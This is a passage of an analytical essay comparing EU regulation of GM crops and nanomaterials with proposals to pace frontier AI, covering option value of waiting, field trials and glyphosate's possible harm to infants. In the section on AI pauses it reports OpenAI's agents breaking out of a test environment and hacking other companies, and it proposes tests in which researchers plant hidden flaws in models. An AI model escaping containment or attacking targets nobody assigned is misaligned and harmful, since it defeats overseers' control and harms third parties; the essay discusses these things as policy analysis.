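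A 2015 directive formalized EU governments' freedom to keep GM crops from being planted on their territory. A government can now ask a company to leave its territory out of an application, and if the company declines, the government can ban planting on grounds such as land use, farm policy or socio-economic effects. It needs no evidence of harm, but its reasons may not contradict the European Food Safety Authority's environmental risk assessment. Seventeen member states and four regions opted out within months.

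States with an opt-out could refuse a GM crop at home and still vote against it in Brussels, and many voted against MON810 in 2017. Supporters of the opt-out had hoped it would stop these states from blocking crops for everyone else. The EU's 2026 law on gene-edited plants mostly replaces the vote for category 1 plants with a check against published genetic criteria.

### The case for voting on values

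Toxicologists can estimate whether a maize variety harms rats or butterflies, but their expertise does not settle whether a country should let a few seed companies gain more control over its farming, or who should pay to keep GM and organic fields apart. The latter questions matter even if the crop is perfectly safe, and elected governments have a better claim to answer them than a scientific panel does. The EU's guidance on precaution leaves politicians to decide what risk is acceptable. Even Hundleby and Harwood, who favour GM crops, accept that governments need to consider social and economic changes alongside the science.

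This is a good argument for letting governments decide, but it gives weaker support to the way they decided before 2015. Under the safeguard clause, governments could act only on evidence of risk, so those with other objections had to present them as scientific ones, which EFSA then rejected. When governments vote without giving reasons, a company also can't tell what to correct. The opt-out improved on this by letting governments give their real reasons. It is harder to justify letting Austria decide, based on its own values, what a Spanish farmer may plant, unless the crop's effects cross borders.

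### Nanomaterials without a vote

Most nanomaterials reach the EU market without a vote. Under REACH, a company submits its registration and can begin production or import after three weeks unless the European Chemicals Agency objects. A cosmetics company notifies the Commission six months before it sells a product containing a nanomaterial, and can usually go ahead if the Commission does not intervene. Allowing sales unless regulators object helps explain why so many nanomaterials went on sale with incomplete data.

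Some uses do require a vote, including new food additives and the ultraviolet filters in sunscreen. These votes can be quick. Titanium dioxide, a white food colouring, consists partly of nanoparticles. In May 2021 EFSA concluded that it could no longer consider the colouring safe. Governments backed a ban that autumn, and the Commission adopted it in January 2022. The governments had an unfavourable scientific opinion to act on, and few voters cared about the colouring.

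### Drug-style approval for AI

Several proposals for frontier AI would give a regulator the kind of power the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has over medicines. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation and defines it as mandatory testing combined with a veto based on the results. A drug company runs the tests the agency wants because it cannot sell the drug otherwise, and the results give the agency a basis for its decision. A company with other drugs in development also has a reason to keep the agency's trust. The EU procedure for GM crops fits this definition, except that the body that assesses the tests does not hold the veto.

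Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval workable for medicines and find that frontier AI meets them poorly:

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A definable product | A molecule | A model that others can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Identifiable developers | Companies that register a drug before testing it on people | A few large companies, but perhaps many small ones as training gets cheaper |
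| Measurable risks | Known harms, such as liver damage, in large samples | Harms that may never have occurred before |
| Visible testing | The agency follows the trials | Internal tests that companies may not document or share |
| Visible development | Secret sales are difficult | Large training runs may be detectable, but not necessarily abroad |

They consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk and the difficulty of enforcement to be the greatest obstacles. AI testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour tend to look for dangers people have already imagined. Financial stress tests before 2008 had the same weakness and did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Enforcement is imperfect even for medicines. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26. American agencies employ over 60,000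 bank examiners, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

Approval just before release may also come too late. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but thieves could steal an unreleased model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run. With no model to test yet, the agency would have to rely on predictions, the record of earlier models and the developer's security plans.

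Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation. American drug law began in 1906 without a veto over most medicines. It added review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Registration, incident reports and standard evaluations could similarly produce the knowledge that an AI regulator would need. In an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) suggested trying parts of the system without creating a whole FDA, partly because AI rules might be easier to reverse than others. The GM record gives little support for that hope, since the EU took a decade to correct its rule on gene-edited plants. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that, under a gradual approach, the worst harm might happen before regulators have learned enough to prevent it.

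### Amodei's outline for legislation

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the United States to go further than testing and disclosure. In June 2026, Amodei called for regulation modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with a plan that OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which an outside evaluator could not block anything. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a general pause and outlined a law with five elements:

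- Risk assessments. Companies would assess each new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block releases, internal use and training.
- Embedded evaluators. Outsiders would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
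- A speed limit. A much more capable model could not help build its successors until a waiting period had passed, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- Pacing. The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei prefers to do this by blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security.

The government would make the decisions, leaving some to what Amodei calls a "qualified agency". The evidence would be the companies' risk assessments, the test results and the evaluators' reports. The standard for blocking a model is "an unacceptable risk to the public", so the decision-maker would have to judge how large the risk is and whether the public should accept it. The EU gives the first question to EFSA and the second to governments. Giving both to one agency would avoid a deadlock between two bodies, but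 technical officials would then have to make a political choice.

Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that any process could avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). The EU's experience suggests Lifland is right. Its GM procedure was very well defined, but governments still could not agree on what was acceptable.

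Deadlines matter less than what happens when the agency misses one. Under a power to block, a model goes ahead unless the agency acts, as a nanomaterial does under REACH. The waiting period would also end unless the agency extended it. Parekh argues that the power over training and the capability thresholds together come close to a "license to train". If Congress did write a true licence, the agency's inaction would instead keep a model from being trained, just as inaction kept 1507 out of European fields.

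The pressure on an AI agency would also differ from the pressure on European governments. A company held back while its rivals move ahead will complain loudly and may go to court, while the people protected by the delay will probably never know it. An overworked agency with only a power to block could satisfy the company by doing nothing. Its most likely error would therefore be a missed harm, whereas the EU's deadlock over planting mainly risked false alarms. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared AI evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. A power to block training partly meets that objection, if the agency is willing to use it.

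Amodei would also let American states adopt stricter rules, with federal law as "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). This resembles the European opt-out, which works for maize because a field stays where it is. But a state that restricts the training of dangerous models can still be harmed by one trained elsewhere. Restrictions in California, however, would affect users everywhere, because several of the leading companies are based there.

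Congress may not pass any of this. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto it (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that some Republicans will cooperate. If the two parties cannot agree, companies will remain free to train and release frontier models without federal approval.

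## Learning while waiting: trials, pauses and review dates

A regulator who expects a product to turn out well can still have good reason to delay it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that when a step is hard to undo and better information is coming, waiting has value because the decision-maker can avoid the step if the news is bad. Economists call this the option value of waiting, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right but not the obligation to buy something later.

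### When waiting pays

Demont, Wesseler and Tollens, in *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, explain the idea with the example of a farmer considering a switch to GM sugar beet. The switch requires a new planting machine at a net cost of €1,600. The GM crop will earn the farmer an extra €300 or €100 a year forever, depending on the price of sugar beet. Both amounts are equally likely, and the farmer will know which it is after one year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, €300 a year is worth €3,000 today and €100 a year is worth €1,000.

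| | Expected gain |
| --- | --- |
| Buy the machine now | €400 |
| Wait a year, learn the price, and buy only if it is high | €636 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, and buy anyway | €364 |

Waiting costs the farmer a year of extra income but avoids the bad purchase. The last row shows that waiting helps only if the farmer learns something during the year. Even with only a price forecast, waiting beats buying now as long as the forecast is right more than 74 percent of the time.

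The argument for waiting also depends on the machine being hard to resell. A farmer who could sell it again for €1,600 should buy it now and see what happens. Lasting benefits also weaken the argument, because they offset lasting costs. With a one-off grant of €500 for switching, buying now is worth €900 and waiting only €864. Some GM crops bring a lasting benefit because farmers who grow them spray fewer toxic chemicals and so avoid lasting harm to their health.

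In 2000, Gollier, Jullien and Treich studied harms that build up gradually and found that expecting better science justifies more caution today only if people have certain attitudes to risk. Someone who will soon know more can also take a little more risk now, because they can cut back later if the news is bad.

### Wesseler's rule for GM crops

Justus Wesseler, an agricultural economist, adapted this reasoning into a rule for releasing GM crops. Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2002), in *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, applied it to the EU. A government should release the crop now only if

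*W* > (*I* − *R*) × *β* / (*β* − 1)

where

*β* = 1/2 − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √[((*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − 1/2)² + 2*r*/*σ*²]

- *W* is the present value of the net reversible benefits, such as higher yields, which stop when farmers stop growing the crop.
- *I* is the irreversible cost, such as the spread of engineered genes to wild plants.
- *R* is the irreversible benefit, such as lasting pesticide damage avoided. The rule assumes that *I* is greater than *R*.
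- *r* is the risk-free interest rate.
- *δ* is the return lost by waiting, as a yearly share of *W*.
- *σ* is the volatility of *W*, meaning the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes.

*β* has no simple meaning, but it is always above 1, so the multiplier *β*/(*β* − 1) is also above 1. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the multiplier is exactly 1.

| *r* | *δ* | *σ* | *β* | Multiplier |
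| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 4% | 4% | 40% | 1.37 | 3.7 |
| 4% | 8% | 20% | 3.56 | 1.4 |

At 20 percent volatility, the benefits must be twice the net irreversible costs, and at 40 percent, about 3.7 times. The required multiple falls if waiting costs more, as in the last row.

Oddly for a theory of precaution, the rule treats *W* as uncertain but *I* and *R* as known, so the multiplier reflects the value of learning more about farm income. The dispute over GM crops was mostly about *I*. Demont and his co-authors therefore rearrange the rule to ask how large an irreversible cost the EU should tolerate.

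They estimated the volatility for herbicide-tolerant sugar beet from farmers' profit margins between 1973 and 1995. The multiplier ranged from 1.25 in France to 3.69 in Finland and averaged 1.67. The reversible benefits were €199 per hectare a year and the irreversible benefits were €1.59, so the tolerable cost was 1.59 + 199/1.67, or about €121 per hectare. Across the EU, this is €103 million a year, or roughly €1 per household. The EU gave up about €169 million a year in benefits by keeping the beet out.

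The three economists have leaned both ways on whether €1 is a lot. In 2002 they doubted that households would accept the loss of biodiversity for less than €1, given how much people said they would pay to avoid GM food. If so, the EU's moratorium was right. In the chapter with the farmer example, Demont and colleagues instead doubted that the damage would reach the threshold, which was 76 times their estimate of the crop's irreversible environmental benefits. The second argument seems better if the issue is actual damage, since people may pay to avoid GM food for reasons unrelated to biodiversity. But the estimate of the benefits was deliberately low, which inflates the 76. Measuring the beet's effect on wildlife, as Britain was doing at the time, would have been more useful than either argument.

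### Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations

The British government commissioned the Farm Scale Evaluations in 1999. According to Scott (2012), who published some of the data, researchers studied how managing herbicide-tolerant GM crops might affect farmland wildlife, compared with the weed control used on conventional crops. They did not set out to test food safety or the movement of genes.

Three research institutes jointly ran the trials on commercial farms. For each crop they used roughly 60 to 70 fields, enough for a good chance of detecting a 50 percent difference in wildlife numbers. They split each field in two, chose at random which half got the GM crop, and counted weeds, seeds and insects in both. The two halves had the same soil, weather and farmer, so those factors could not explain a consistent difference. The seed industry had agreed not to grow the crops commercially until the trials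 were over.

*Largest ever GM crop trials deliver inconclusive results* (Times Higher Education, 2003) reported the first results, which came out in October 2003. The results for winter oilseed rape followed in 2005.

| Crop | Effect of the GM system on wildlife |
| --- | --- |
| Sugar beet and fodder beet | Worse than conventional |
| Spring oilseed rape | Worse than conventional |
| Maize | Better than conventional for many groups |
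| Winter oilseed rape | Mixed: fewer broad-leaved weeds, bees and butterflies, but more grass weeds |

These results support a different conclusion for each crop, so the word "inconclusive" in the headline was misleading. The effects of GM management came from the weedkillers rather than the inserted genes. *Responses of plants and invertebrate trophic groups to contrasting herbicide regimes* (2003) reports that the abundance of some invertebrate groups differed up to tenfold depending on which crop was grown, while GM management had a relatively small effect.

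The maize result was the most disputed. The Soil Association, an organic farming group, told a parliamentary committee in *GM Food* (2003) that the maize results were invalid because the weedkillers used on both kinds of maize were inappropriate. It had a point, because many of the conventional fields had received atrazine, a long-lasting weedkiller that the EU was about to withdraw. A later analysis found that without atrazine the GM maize would still have an advantage, though a smaller one. The Soil Association was less consistent when it used the beet and oilseed rape results from the same programme as evidence for a ban.

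The environment department passed the findings to its statutory advisers and announced stricter conditions for future trials, according to DEFRA's *Farm scale evaluation results* (2003). Down To Earth's *on trial* notes that the companies also had to send the findings to the EU countries handling their applications. In March 2004 the government said it would oppose growing the GM beet and oilseed rape as farmers had managed them in the trials, but would accept the maize under conditions. Bayer withdrew the maize within weeks because it thought the conditions made the crop uneconomic. British farmers therefore ended up growing none of these crops, but the government had decided on each crop using evidence it did not have in 1999.

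### Waiting without a plan, and selling without waiting

The EU moratorium overlapped with the British trials, but the governments behind it named neither an experiment that would settle the safety question nor an end date. Although the EU funded research on GM safety in those years, the governments were holding out for labelling rules, so no result could have ended the moratorium and the delay had little option value.

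With nanomaterials the EU did the reverse, funding safety research while companies sold the products. This can be a sensible way to learn if regulators can withdraw a product quickly and the damage stops when they do. Researchers can also learn things they couldn't in a laboratory, such as how much of a material people come into contact with. But they need to know which products contain the material, and for years they had no compulsory register or labels to consult. Europeans had been eating titanium dioxide as a food colouring for decades when EFSA stopped considering it safe.

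The British approach of releasing a product on a small scale and measuring the effects falls between a complete halt and full release. It suits harms that appear locally and soon, but is much less suitable for a gene that spreads through wild plants over decades, or for anything that could escape the trial and copy itself.

### Review dates and expiry dates

A review date obliges officials to look at a rule again, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing. An expiry date ends the rule unless they renew it. The rat study for GM crops, for instance, is still compulsory years after the date set for its review. With an expiry date, the same inaction would have ended the requirement.

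An expiry date can fail too. Because the renewal of MON810 for planting is still pending, its ten-year permit has lasted for 28.

Which clause is better depends on the error that lawmakers fear most. An expiry date suits a restriction on something that is probably harmless, such as a crop with a small edit, because officials then have to justify keeping it. If a restriction is meant to prevent a catastrophe, letting it lapse because an agency was busy would be reckless. Lawmakers could instead leave it in place, set a deadline for the research, and say in advance which findings would justify loosening it. The Commission's guidelines of 2000 do not call for either the deadline or the advance statement.

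### Pauses in frontier AI

In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, and the companies carried on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the pause made little sense then because nobody could say what they would do with it. In his view, the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

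In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that now has 1,386 signatures. They say that society "may need the option to buy time" if AI starts to automate AI research, and that the tools to slow the whole frontier do not exist yet. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they do not ask for a pause. In terms of option value, they are asking for the ability to wait, which is worth having even if nobody uses it.

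The same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

No incident prompted Anthropic's delay in November. According to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy). It also promised not to use any model that advances the frontier for research on making AI more capable during the first 14 days after training that model.

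The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain, as did Gould and Bostock in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026):

| Measure | AI Futures Project (medians) | Gould and Bostock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | No estimate |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days until superintelligence |
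| Wait of 60 to 90 days for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The waiting periods gain more because they apply to every new AI model, although researchers can keep working with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. The two columns roughly agree, but this is weak confirmation because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. That model's forecasts of how fast AI will speed up its own development are very uncertain.

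None of these measures would provide the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, compares the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the 14-day wait to slowing to 85 km/h.

### What a pause would have to teach

Even a short delay can be valuable if it produces information that could change a decision. The farmer gained from waiting because a low price would have changed the decision. Likewise, an AI pause has option value only if it could produce a result that would make the company train a different model, add a safeguard or wait longer.

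Most of what Amodei describes is repair work. Better security and alignment make an accident less likely, so they can justify a delay by themselves, but they don't tell anyone whether to go ahead. In the announcement Amodei says that Anthropic now requires a higher standard than it had, without saying how it will measure whether the next model meets it. Here are some experiments whose results could change the decision:

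- A hired team of hackers tries to steal the model's weights. If they succeed, the company should not train a more dangerous model until it has fixed the weakness.
- One group of researchers trains a hidden flaw into a model, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. If they usually fail, passing the same tests says little about the next model.
- Researchers let large groups of agents work together for weeks in a sealed environment. If the agents start attacking targets that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's did, the company should not use them in groups that large.

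The first two could probably produce useful answers within six weeks. The third is harder to fit into a fixed period. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) expects stronger models to have more problems that take a long time to appear, and suggests a minimum test period that starts at 10 days and might rise to 90. The developer would register a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, and its staff could use the model only for safety testing until the period ended. Another option annawang mentions is to wait until the developer has met some condition. This fits the logic of option value better, because a fixed period can end without anyone learning anything, but an auditor can check a date much more easily than a claim that a model is now well understood.

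Some questions may be impossible to answer yet, however long the pause. Amodei's bacteria comparison could apply again if the systems of 2028 differ from today's models as much as today's differ from those of 2023. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that time gained late in the process is more valuable, because the risks are greater then and more capable AI systems can help with the research. If so, a society that can manage only one long pause should save it for later. But the right moment is hard to recognise, and a pause that comes too late is useless.

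The AI Futures Project also proposes requiring companies to use the time for safety research. They would have to devote a minimum share of their computing power to it, perhaps 5 percent at first and 25 percent later, and publish the results and nearly all the code. A company could still disguise work on capabilities as safety research, but its rivals would get the results too. However, companies would keep their best methods out of research they had to publish, which could make the findings less relevant to their newest models. Even so, this proposal is closer to the Farm Scale Evaluations than a fixed waiting period is, because it requires research as well as a delay.

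### Rivals who do not wait

The farmer would lose only a year's extra income by waiting. But if a competitor would use that year to take part of the market, and the farmer expected to lose more than about 17 percent of all later income as a result, buying now would be better, even though the farmer would learn just as much about the price by waiting. In Wesseler's rule, a competitor raises *δ*. At 40 percent volatility and 4 percent interest, raising *δ* from 4 to 20 percent cuts the multiplier from 3.7 to about 1.5.

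An AI company that waits alone also prevents less harm, because a rival can cause the same catastrophe. If five companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. That total falls to 38 percent if a single company learns enough from a pause to halve its risk, and to 23 percent if all five do. This is the main reason to prefer a rule for everyone over voluntary restraint.

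A reader of StanislavKrym's post takes the argument further, reasoning that if a careful company thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well when it gets there first, and a 60 percent chance when a rival does, then stopping alone makes the outcome worse. The arithmetic is right, but every company can use it, since each tends to consider itself the careful one. Another reader asked whether Anthropic's delay was a real sacrifice or just a natural gap between training runs. Rivals who suspect it was just a gap have little reason to slow down in return. The outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside the companies could check whether a pause is real.

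Competition with China limits how long American companies can wait, even if they all wait together. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The two to five months that a waiting period might gain would fit within that lead, but a year or two probably would not. A slowdown in the United States would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require an international agreement.

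A long pause might also be hard to reverse. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that investors who lost confidence during a pause might not return for a long time. Waiting would then have an irreversible downside, which the simple argument for option value leaves out. This objection is weak against a delay of six weeks or even 90 days, but more serious against a halt of several years. Even then, investors seem unlikely to stay away for good, given the high demand for existing models.

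## Whether harm was prevented

European farmers have planted very few GM crops since 1998, and nobody has traced a health or environmental disaster in Europe to them. Europe's own experience cannot show whether the restrictions prevented a disaster or none was coming. Suppose a regulator in 1998 saw a 10 percent chance that a crop was harmful and kept it out. Twenty years without harm would leave the estimate at 10 percent, because even a harmful crop does no damage if nobody plants it. If another country planted the crop, had an 80 percent chance of noticing any harm, and noticed none, the estimate would fall to about 2 percent. Much of the best evidence on what Europe's restrictions prevented therefore comes from countries that planted the crops.

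Researchers can make three comparisons:

- Places with and without the restriction. This is the most direct test, but countries also differ in diet, health care and farming, and those differences can hide a small effect.
- Predictions and outcomes. A prediction that names a specific harm can turn out wrong, provided somebody looks for the harm.
- Restricted and unrestricted products. If two similar products fall under different rules, their records can show whether the rule was aimed at the real danger.

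### GM food on two continents

North Americans have eaten food made from GM soybeans and maize since 1996. Western Europeans eat much less of it, although their livestock eat GM feed. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by the main scientific advisory body in the United States, used this contrast to look for diseases that GM food might be causing:

| Condition | North America | Britain or western Europe |
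| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers in general | Some rose and some fell, with no visible change after 1996 | Similar patterns |
| Breast cancer | Rose | Rose similarly |
| Coeliac disease | Rising since before 1996 | Rose similarly |
| Food allergies | Rose | Hospital admissions rose at about the same rate |
| Autism diagnoses | Rose steeply from the early 1990s | Rose steeply from the early 1990s |

The committee also reviewed chemical analyses, animal experiments and the health of livestock. It found nothing to suggest that the GM foods on sale were riskier than their conventional counterparts. It acknowledged weaknesses in the comparison of disease trends between countries: cancers can take decades to appear, some other change could have hidden an effect, and the countries measured several conditions differently. The comparison is good evidence against a large effect, but it could not detect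 a 1 percent rise in a common cancer.

Later reviews reached the same conclusion. *Genetically modified foods and human health* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) compared national time trends again and found no consistent causal link between GM food and cancer, allergies, reproductive harm or other chronic disease.

The specific fears of around 2000 have not come true either. One was that antibiotic-resistance genes would pass from food to gut bacteria. In one experiment, a small amount of a soybean's inserted gene survived to the end of the small intestine in patients with a surgical opening there, but researchers found none in the faeces of people with intact bowels. The National Academies committee found no reproducible case of such a gene moving into human gut bacteria or human cells. It was less satisfied with the checks for allergens, because tests before sale could miss an allergen that people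 have never encountered, and nobody had taken steps towards checking for allergies after sale since an earlier committee report in 2004.

However, the foods in this comparison had all passed some kind of safety check, including in the United States. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer put a Brazil nut gene into a soybean to improve animal feed. Blood serum from people with nut allergies reacted to the new protein, and Pioneer abandoned the bean before selling it. That test probably prevented serious harm. The transatlantic comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether testing was worthwhile, but it does show that Europe's additional restrictions probably did not protect its consumers from any large harm.

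### Weeds, insects and butterflies

GM crops have changed farming more visibly than health. *Environmental impacts of genetically modified crops* (Noack, Engist and colleagues, 2024) reports that concern about the crops' direct effects on the environment has declined, but that the crops have indirectly changed how farmers work, including pesticide use and the expansion of farmland.

Insect-resistant crops have mostly done what their developers promised. Choices' *Public concerns farm level performance and the GM crop debate* cites a 2016 study by Perry and colleagues that compared American farms between 1998 and 2011. Farmers growing insect-resistant maize used 11 percent less insecticide than other maize farmers, while those growing herbicide-tolerant soybeans used 28 percent more herbicide than other soybean farmers. The extra herbicide was on average less toxic, so the estimated environmental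 impact was about the same. But some of the early benefits faded as weeds became resistant.

Resistance in weeds is the clearest case of a harm that regulators allowed. If farmers spray the same weedkiller on the same fields every year, the few plants that survive it will multiply. In 1997 Monsanto scientists argued that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to the weedkiller glyphosate under field conditions. Within three years, resistant horseweed was growing in soybean fields in Delaware, and farmers across the Americas have since had to add older weedkillers or plough more. Europe has largely avoided glyphosate resistance in its arable fields, but British wheat farmers, who grow no GM wheat, have struggled for decades with black-grass that tolerates several conventional weedkillers.

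Insects have adapted too. By 2023 entomologists had counted 26 cases in which a pest had evolved enough resistance to make a Bt crop less effective in the field, involving 11 species in seven countries. In 30 other cases they found no loss of susceptibility. American regulators had expected resistance and required growers to plant refuges, areas of non-Bt crop where susceptible insects survive and breed with resistant ones. This requirement costs far less than a ban, and it seems to work where farmers comply and the Bt plants produce enough toxin.

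The monarch butterfly shows that a warning can correctly identify a species at risk but mistake the cause. In 1999 a laboratory study found that Bt maize pollen killed monarch caterpillars. Field studies two years later found that the risk was negligible for most varieties, because few caterpillars ate enough pollen to be harmed. Meanwhile, glyphosate sprayed on herbicide-tolerant crops was killing milkweed, the only plant the caterpillars eat. One study estimated that milkweed in the American Midwest fell by 58 percent between 1999 and 2010. Ecologists still dispute how much the loss of milkweed contributed to the monarch's decline, but it is a more plausible cause than the pollen.

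Fears for bees, like the fear about pollen and monarchs, have not been borne out. Germany and later Poland banned planting MON810 maize partly because its pollen might harm bees, but according to *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, no evidence suggests that the Bt protein does.

### Glyphosate and newborn babies

Herbicide-tolerant crops may also have harmed people who never ate them. *Genetically Modified Plants in Agriculture* explains that the new trait removed a natural limit on how much glyphosate farmers used, because soybeans could now survive it.

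Brazil effectively allowed GM soybeans in 2004, and its farmers' use of glyphosate rose from about 39,500 tonnes in 2000 to 127,600 in 2010. In *Down the River*, Dias, Rocha and Soares (2020) studied births in 1,119 municipalities in the main soybean regions. They used soil and climate data to predict where GM soybeans would raise yields most, then looked at births downstream from those places. They did this rather than simply compare heavy and light users of glyphosate because places that adopt a new technology often also become richer, which affects babies' health.

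- The average increase in glyphosate use upstream raised infant mortality by 0.88 deaths per 1,000 births, or about 5 percent. Across the region this came to 503 deaths a year.
- An increase in glyphosate use downstream had no effect.
- The effect was significant only where enough rain fell during the spraying season and the soil eroded easily. Rain during the rest of the year made no difference.
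- About three quarters of the extra deaths came from respiratory problems and conditions arising around birth. This fits laboratory evidence that glyphosate can damage placental cells.
- There was no sign of the effect before 2004.

These checks make it hard to blame general economic change. The evidence against glyphosate specifically is weaker. Nobody had recorded how much each municipality used, so Dias and colleagues divided up the national total by soybean area, and they had very few measurements of water quality. They argue that other weedkillers cannot explain the result because farmers used less of them once they had GM seed. Fungicides are harder to rule out, because growers began spraying them on the same fields in the same rainy season after soybean rust, a fungal disease, reached Brazil in 2001. The study is therefore better evidence that runoff from soybean fields harmed babies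 than that glyphosate did.

*Glyphosate exposure and GM seed rollout unequally reduced perinatal health* (Reynier and Rubin, 2025) compared rural US counties that were more and less suited to GM maize, soybeans and cotton, using over 9 million births from 1990 to 2013 (University of Oregon, *Study links popular herbicide to problems with infant health*). Birth weight and length of pregnancy followed similar trends in both groups until 1996, then worsened in the more suitable counties. At average exposure, babies weighed 23 to 32 grams less, around 1 percent of a normal birth weight, and were born about a day earlier. The reduction in weight was 12 times as large for the tenth of babies with the lowest expected weight as for the tenth with the highest. Reynier and Rubin estimate that the additional premature births cost $750 million to $1.1 billion a year.

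Ferraro, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Perhaps Still the Lesser Evil*, retested the American result and did not reproduce it. They used seed sales to measure which areas had adopted GM crops, which was more accurate than the data in earlier studies. They also tried a second approach, based on changes in glyphosate products after cheaper generic versions appeared. Neither approach showed a consistent effect on twelve measures of infant health between 1995 and 2013. They also found signs that areas adopting GM crops were changing in other ways that could affect health, which would undermine the first study's method.

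In another natural experiment, an economist used a disease that kills bats to link insecticides to infant deaths. The toxicologists Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to it in *Bats, bugs, and babies*. They argue that even if the disease coincided with more spraying and more deaths, this does not show that the spraying caused the deaths. The objection also applies to the American glyphosate study. It is weaker against the Brazilian one, because a rival cause would also have to travel downstream and depend on rain in the spraying season.

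Studies that test pregnant women's urine for glyphosate measure exposure directly, but they cannot rule out that other differences between the women explain the results. *Associations between Prenatal Urinary Biomarkers of Glyphosate and Aminomethylphosphonic Acid* reports mixed results from these studies. Higher levels were associated with lower birth weight in an Indiana group and with premature birth in other groups, but a large Canadian study found no link with premature birth or shorter pregnancy. Overall, the evidence makes harm to infants plausible, especially downstream of heavy spraying in Brazil, but does not establish it.

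### Whether European assessors would have caught it

EU assessors examine each engineered plant separately. When a company applies only to import a soybean, they do not consider how growing it affects a river in Brazil, even if the beans grown beside that river feed European pigs. If glyphosate did kill infants there, Europe's restrictions on planting did not protect them.

An application to grow the soybean in Europe would have covered more, because the company must also describe how weed control would change. But a different set of assessors reviews the safety of the herbicide under pesticide law. The United States also splits the work this way. The National Academies committee describes one process for the plant and another for the new exposure from spraying it.

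Neither assessment was likely to detect an effect as small as the one in Brazil. A researcher needs roughly 360,000 births in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 17.6 to 18.5 deaths per 1,000 births. No animal study is close to that size. Larger doses can make up for a small number of animals, but only if the animals respond to the chemical as human babies do.

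The harm would probably have become apparent only after farmers began using the crop, through records of spraying, water samples and births. Rubin told his university that the United States still does not track when farmers apply glyphosate or its presence in water. Among the European programmes, Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations came closest to testing for this harm because they studied the crop together with its weedkiller, but they measured only effects on wildlife.

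Europe's GM rules did not keep glyphosate out of Europe either. It accounts for about a third of the herbicides used in the EU by weight, and in 2023 the European Commission renewed its approval for ten years. The rules did stop farmers from spraying it over growing GM crops, so they may have unintentionally prevented some harm.

### Long carbon nanotubes

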